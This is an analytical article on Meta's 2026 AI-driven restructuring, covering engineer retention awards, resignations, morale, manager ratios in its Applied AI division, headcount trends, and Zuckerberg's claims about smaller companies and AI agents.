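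The largest offers went to engineers whom Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to hire. An award of $1 million over three years adds about $333,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the median Meta employee's total pay in 2025, which was $388,200 according to the Miami Herald, citing WIRED. Meta could afford many such awards. Each year, a thousand of them would cost about 8% of what the May layoffs would save, assuming that each employee costs $500,000 a year.

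Money didn't always persuade engineers to stay. Orosz confirmed that three engineers with Anthropic offers received counteroffers of more than $1 million from Meta. Two declined, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later and gave up the shares.

In another case, a senior engineer whom Meta had forced into AI training work was willing to join Google for less pay and resigned. Meta offered a retention award. The engineer told Google about it, and Google raised its offer above Meta's.

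These cases fit the claim that the most employable people leave first, but they fit the word "mercenary" less well. An engineer who is ready to take a pay cut isn't working only for money. The motives of the three who left for Anthropic are less clear. Orosz notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can match Meta's pay, let employees sell some shares, and were expected to go public within 3 to 12 months. An engineer who turned down $1 million might still earn more there than at Meta.

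The awards may also encourage the behaviour Orosz worries about. Two recipients told him that they had only said they were resigning and hadn't had to show Meta a competing offer. If colleagues learn that resigning can bring $400,000, people who would have stayed have a reason to threaten to leave, and those who stay quietly may feel foolish. A company that will pay $1 million to keep an engineer doesn't regard that engineer as interchangeable, but Meta seems to have recognised these people's value only after they decided to leave.

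Fear of layoffs also drove away people whom Meta kept. One AI infrastructure engineer guessed the chance of being laid off at 50%, against a company-wide rate of 10%, and so began looking for work a few weeks before 20 May. The engineer survived the layoffs and turned down offers from Google and several start-ups after a reorganisation brought a supportive manager. A month later one of the start-ups offered more shares, and the engineer resigned, partly out of worry about another round of layoffs in early 2027. In Britain, employees whose planned layoffs Meta cancelled had already started looking for other jobs.

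### How large the wave was

Nobody has published the number of resignations. Orosz describes a wave of them, but he counts offers and conversations, and his sources are engineers who chose to talk to him. Engineers who are content at Meta have little reason to write to a newsletter about its decline. Orosz also takes a side, telling companies that want to hire from Meta to "go for it" and quoting a software developer at Notion who urges friends at Meta to leave.

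Meta's headcount shows no exodus by the end of June. It fell by about 3,400 in six months, excluding the people laid off in May, who were still counted as employees. The January dismissals in Reality Labs probably explain about 1,500 of the 3,400. The remaining 1,900 or so made up 2.4% of the December workforce. New hires could hide a larger number of resignations, and the departures Orosz describes mostly came later. The loss of a few hundred irreplaceable engineers also wouldn't be visible in a total of 75,000.

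Departures of well-known people are also weak evidence. The Straits Times mentions Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had led Meta's AI research since 2013. He left at the end of 2025, before Project OT existed, after Zuckerberg made him report to Alexandr Wang. He told the Financial Times that Wang had "no experience with research". His complaint was about who ran AI research and where it was heading, not about job security.

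Engineers also have a financial reason to leave that has little to do with AI. Meta's shares cost around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, when it awarded many employees shares to be released over several years. In August 2026 they cost $540. An engineer who received $400,000 of shares in 2023, spread over four years, would get 500 shares a year, worth $270,000 at the August price instead of the intended $100,000. If Meta replaced the award with another worth $100,000 a year, the engineer's annual pay would fall by $170,000.

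Many employees face a drop like this around the end of 2026, and Orosz found that engineers disagreed about what would follow. Some expect more resignations regardless, but others think unusually large share awards could prevent them. One engineer planned to start a company but agreed to wait until the end of the year after managers hinted at new shares that might be worth more than $1 million. Such people are staying for the money, as Orosz argues, but possibly because of Meta's share price rather than fear of AI.

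### The case against the argument

Meta still pays very well, although its median pay fell by 7% in 2025 and it trimmed annual raises by 5% in February 2026. The Miami Herald contrasts this with the packages of up to $100 million that Zuckerberg reportedly offered AI researchers. That gap predates Project OT and could cause resentment on its own.

Meta has also performed well while its employees were unhappy. Its revenue kept growing, and Orosz himself wrote that it was on track to overtake Google in advertising revenue in 2026. He also credits Meta for Muse Spark, which then stood seventh in a ranking of AI models by capability, ahead of Google's Gemini. Meta says the drafted engineers' data helped train a model it released in July, so people who hated their assignment may still have contributed to the model.

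None of this refutes Orosz, because his prediction concerns the next several years. This year's advertising revenue comes mostly from products that Meta built earlier. If people who understand those products leave, the effects would appear later, as slower repairs or fewer new products. Muse Spark is better evidence for Meta, since the company developed it during the turmoil, but it doesn't show whether the people who built it will stay to build the next model.

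Meta also probably had no selfless culture to lose. Orosz remembers its engineers as motivated and devoted to their products, and mentions the little red book of company values that Facebook put on their desks in 2012. But in 2022 he wrote that Facebook's focus on individual impact led some people to chase short-term, measurable wins, because they expected less reward for teamwork. The events of 2026 could have strengthened an existing tendency for employees to put their own interests first.

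Zuckerberg described the new structure in almost the opposite way to Orosz. In his memo on the layoffs, quoted by Fortune, he wrote that employees valued "greater ownership" and the chance to "execute their vision" without bureaucracy. A small team can offer both, and some talented engineers would find that a better reason to stay than money. But this argument was hard to make to employees whom Meta had just assigned to write puzzles without asking them.

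### Attempts to repair morale

Bosworth admitted in a memo to staff that Meta had handled parts of the AI restructuring badly. The company also increased its budgets for travel, events and office perks such as snacks, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites WIRED. Zuckerberg also promised more stability and announced a hackathon for July.

Perks seem to matter to people, though they are easy to mock, especially at a company where some workers went round the offices collecting free snacks and laptop chargers two days before the layoffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). During the 2023 cuts, current and former employees complained about losing the small extras that had made work fun (Fortune, 2023).

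Employees complained in 2026 mainly about job security and control over their work, which perks such as snacks and travel did not address. Meta came closer to addressing these complaints when it let some drafted engineers return to their teams and paused the tracking. In August, according to The Next Web, Bosworth told employees to stop citing gains from AI as a reason for time off. Employees evidently hoped to share in those gains, which Project OT had proposed using to shrink teams.

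Little direct evidence shows how employees received these measures. Many distrusted the promise about layoffs, as their replies to Zuckerberg showed. The infrastructure engineer's month with a supportive manager suggests that better management could persuade someone to stay, but not for long if they have a generous offer. Tronco reported that in September Meta began to rebuild its management ranks in Applied AI, but no published figures show whether morale has risen.

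Morale at Meta has recovered from a similar slump before. By September 2023, a few months after the last big round of layoffs, whole divisions were ordering branded T-shirts again, after avoiding the expense for most of the year. One employee took this as a good sign about the company, which had just beaten Wall Street's expectations for two quarters in a row. The Pulse survey score before the drop, 74%, was slightly above the 2017 and 2018 scores, which also suggests that morale had largely recovered.

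Morale may be harder to restore this time. In 2023 employees could reasonably believe that the cuts were over once Meta had corrected its overhiring. The threat to jobs in 2026 comes from AI agents getting better, and Meta is spending heavily to improve them.

A higher Pulse score might reflect resignations rather than better morale. If 55 of 100 employees are favourable and ten of the others resign, the score rises from 55% to 61% without anyone changing their mind. To distinguish recovery from departures, Meta would have to compare how the same people answered both surveys.

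## September 2026: managers return, and what Meta says about its future size

In September 2026 Meta began asking some individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) in Applied AI, the division it had filled with drafted engineers, whether they wanted to be managers again. Business Insider first reported the request, citing four people familiar with the matter. Tronco describes it as part of a recent internal reorganisation.

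The engineers Meta asked could decline. Some had probably managed teams before, because the division included former managers who had become individual contributors. No document or named source has confirmed the story, and Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions. It is not known how many engineers Meta asked, how many accepted, how many people each new manager would have, or whether the new managers would decide ratings, which Meta's pod leads could not do.

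Meta had been preparing for this since June. Bosworth set a goal of about 20 workers per manager, according to Analytics Insight's *Meta’s $14B AI Bet Backfires Internally*. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* describes the 20 as a cap, down from 50. Either way, the division needed many more managers than it had started with. Bosworth also wanted reorganisations to change people's managers less often.

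### How many managers 7,000 people need

The table assumes 7,000 individual contributors, about as many as Meta moved to AI work in the spring, and applies the same limit to managers at every level. It also assumes a manager needs four hours to review each person's work properly.

| People per manager | Managers of individual contributors | All managers below the division's head | Layers of managers below the head | Hours per manager for one round of reviews |
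|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 143 | 2 | 200 |
| 20 | 350 | 368 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 700 | 777 | 3 | 40 |

A manager with 50 people would spend five full working weeks on each round of reviews. With 20 people it would take two weeks.

Going from 50 people per manager to 20 adds 210 managers at the lowest level but no new layer of management, so Meta could reduce its managers' workload and keep the short chain of command it wanted. At ten people per manager, the division would need another layer.

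The new managers would have less time for engineering. If 210 of the 7,000 engineers stopped engineering completely, the division would lose 3% of its hands-on work. The others could make up the loss by becoming about 3% more productive, which means saving roughly 75 minutes in a 40-hour week. Better management could plausibly save that much, since an engineer can easily lose a whole day to a task that someone else has already done. With ten people per manager, the others would have to save about three and a half hours a week, which is much harder.

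### What a flat division lacks

Managers decide which work comes first, notice when someone is stuck, settle disputes and argue for their people's pay and promotion. Software can take over some of a manager's work, such as tracking tasks. But an automatic test can only check whether a coding puzzle works, not whether six months of writing puzzles will hurt an engineer's career. Many people in Applied AI had reason to ask about their careers, because they had not chosen the work.

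When Meta set up the division, Fortune (2026) asked an academic named Spicer about its flat structure. He said that removing layers saves money in the short term but "will create medium-term problems". He thought flat structures work best in organisations of experts, and he included software engineering because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional norms. But he warned that even in these organisations, junior employees get overlooked and line managers can become overloaded and burn out.

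By that reasoning, a flat structure should have suited Applied AI, but peers can coordinate only if they know each other and have work in common. A long-established team of engineers might have managed well with one boss for 50 people. This division was new, and many of its members were working on separate puzzles.

### The flattening of 2023

Meta had also removed managers in 2023, Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", when it asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave. It called this "flattening". Fortune (2023) reported that some managers oversaw only one or two employees and that some teams competed to achieve similar goals. Some employees thought the change was needed.

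At two people per manager, 7,000 individual contributors would need 3,500 managers, so the company had obvious waste to remove. Fortune credited the plan for a leaner organisation with helping Meta's shares recover, and they had risen more than 56% in the first weeks of 2023. That success may have encouraged Zuckerberg to go further in 2026, but Meta had much less to gain from another round because it had already removed the managers who had only two reports.

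In September 2026, Meta was looking for managers, four months after a restructuring that had hit them again. Tronco writes that managers lost their jobs at a disproportionate rate in May, and IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch* reports that some who survived had to become individual contributors.

The terms were better in September than in 2023, because reportedly nobody had to choose between the new role and leaving. A voluntary offer should also attract people who want to manage, which is good for the people they will manage. But Meta had decided twice in just over three years that it had too many managers, so an engineer might reasonably conclude that a technical job was safer.

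### A retreat or an ordinary correction

Tronco calls the request a partial reversal of Meta's restructuring, and there is a good case for this. Fewer layers of management were central to the AI-native structure, and executives had expected small teams with AI tools to need less supervision. Within months, Meta's largest new division needed more managers. Zuckerberg had already promised in June to reduce the number of people each manager oversees.

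The other reading is that Meta set up one division badly and then fixed it. Fifty people per manager is extreme, and Meta had assembled thousands of people in a few months. Even with 20 people per manager, twice as many as in a team of ten, Applied AI would still be fairly flat. There are no published reports that Meta has dissolved its pods, brought back separate titles for engineers and designers, or given pod leads the authority they lacked.

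The second reading fits the evidence better, because the request covers only some people in one division. But it would be weaker if Bosworth's goal of 20 applied to the whole company. The playbook's unit heads oversee 30 to 50 people each, so under that goal a unit of 40 would need two heads or a layer of managers between the head and the pods. Bosworth was answering criticism of his memo about Applied AI, and it is unclear whether he meant the goal to apply beyond Applied AI.

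### "Betting on people"

While Meta was repairing its structure, it was telling the public that it was optimistic about AI and people. In July, about two months after laying off 8,000 people, it ran an advertisement that ended with "we're betting on people and we like those odds. The future is for everyone" (quoted in Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026).

The advertisement made no promise to Meta's employees, though the contrast is awkward. It was mostly about users, whom Meta had "bet on" when it connected them with friends they had lost touch with. Meta could keep betting on users while employing far fewer people.

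Zuckerberg discussed jobs in "The Future Is for Everyone", an essay of about 6,500 words published on 10 August. He wrote that "company sizes may shrink", as they did when technology companies followed the industrial giants, but that this "doesn't mean fewer jobs overall". TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI May Shrink Companies — but Won’t Kill Jobs* summarises his argument that small groups with AI agents could run businesses at a large scale, so there would be more companies with fewer people in each. He also argues that new professions and businesses could appear faster than automation eliminates the old ones. His examples include "world builders" who create games and stories.

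Fortune (2026) presents the essay as an answer to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once predicted mass job losses. Zuckerberg wrote that he didn't understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

His forecast depends on many new companies forming. If companies that employ ten people could manage with four, keeping the same number of jobs would require two and a half times as many companies. The forecast has some historical support, since app developers and social media creators hardly existed a generation ago. But that history doesn't show how quickly the new companies would appear, or whether they would hire the people the old ones had dismissed.

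Zuckerberg argued that the outcome depends on how people use AI, and that the more it serves as "a tool of invention", the more likely individuals' abilities are to grow faster than automation. Yet Meta had recorded its employees' clicks to teach agents ordinary office tasks, which meant automating existing work, a use that Zuckerberg ranked second to invention in his essay.

The essay was hardly reassuring for Meta's staff. Its claim about smaller companies is the assumption behind Project OT, which Reuters revealed 16 days later. In May, Zuckerberg had stopped planning the second wave, but in August he was still saying publicly that companies like his might need fewer people.

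### Headcount after the layoffs

Meta's workforce was shrinking even without a second wave. Meta (2025) reported 78,450 employees at the end of September 2025, and the number rose slightly by December. Meta (2026) then reported a drop to 77,986 by the end of March 2026.

| Date | Employees | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 78,450 | |
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | +415 |
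| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | −879 |
| 30 June 2026, including people laid off in May | 75,472 | −2,514 |
| 30 June 2026, without them | about 67,500 | about −10,500 |

Excluding the May layoffs, Meta lost almost three times as many people in the second quarter as in the first. Either resignations or Meta's decision not to fill 6,000 vacancies could explain this.

Meta expected most of the 8,000 to be out of its headcount by the end of September. If nothing else changed, the total would then have been between about 67,500, if all of them had left, and 71,500, if only half had. Further losses equal to those in the second quarter would have lowered both numbers by 2,500. These are estimates based on the June count, not a September figure from Meta.

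Excluding the 8,000, Meta was about 14% smaller at the end of June than at the end of 2025. Losing another 4,500 people would bring it to roughly 63,000, the size an outside analyst calculated in March for a 20% cut. At the second quarter's pace, that would take less than six months. One quarter is weak evidence for a forecast, and Meta may have started hiring again, but the company could get close to that size without a second wave of layoffs.

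### November, and the cuts in France

Meta seems to have made no company-wide layoffs in November, the month originally set for the second wave. This is consistent with what Zuckerberg had told employees to expect.

Smaller cuts continued. On 10 November, *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (Erculisse, 2026) reported that about 100 employees in France, a third of Meta's staff there, were due to leave. Meta was preparing a voluntary departure plan, with payments generous enough to tempt people to leave, although the headline describes layoffs.

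A hundred people are only about 0.15% of Meta's workforce, so the plan doesn't break Zuckerberg's June promise about company-wide layoffs. But the French office could lose a third of its staff by the end of the year, more than three times the rate of the May cuts.

It is unclear whether this was a new decision or a late part of the May restructuring. French employers have to consult staff representatives before making cuts on this scale, and the consultation can take months. No published evidence connects the French plan to Project OT's November wave.

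Meta can still shrink without breaking the promise by closing a product team, dismissing people for poor performance or leaving posts empty when employees resign. If ten departments each lost 500 people in separate decisions, Meta would be 5,000 people smaller and could still say it had not held a company-wide layoff.

### 2027, and what Meta now says about agents

Meta does not seem to have published a staffing plan for 2027. It has announced plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees, Xinhua reports. Meta could then issue more shares without weakening its existing voting structure. Paying in shares also uses less cash than paying salaries, which is useful because Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter. The plan would make large retention awards easier, but it doesn't show how many people Meta intends to employ.

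Meta still has reason to save money. In the third quarter, its costs rose 68% from a year earlier. Without the $9.89 billion legal settlement, they would have risen about 36%, which is more than the 26% growth in revenue.

Zuckerberg sounded confident in Meta's third-quarter results in October, saying "Our investments are paying off" and that he saw "velocity across the board" (Meta, 2026). He pointed to the launch of Muse and of Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable available. He said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.

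These are signs that Meta can build AI products people want to try, but they don't show whether agents can do more of its employees' work. Zuckerberg's "velocity" could mean that product teams are finishing features faster, but his statement includes no figure to compare with Bosworth's 36%. Bosworth has rejected the idea that AI will completely replace workers, but that doesn't rule out much smaller teams.

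Zuckerberg expected agents to start bringing benefits by early January 2027, within days of when his promise about layoffs ends. If agents have improved as much as he expected, Meta will have a stronger case for smaller teams just as he becomes free to announce more cuts.
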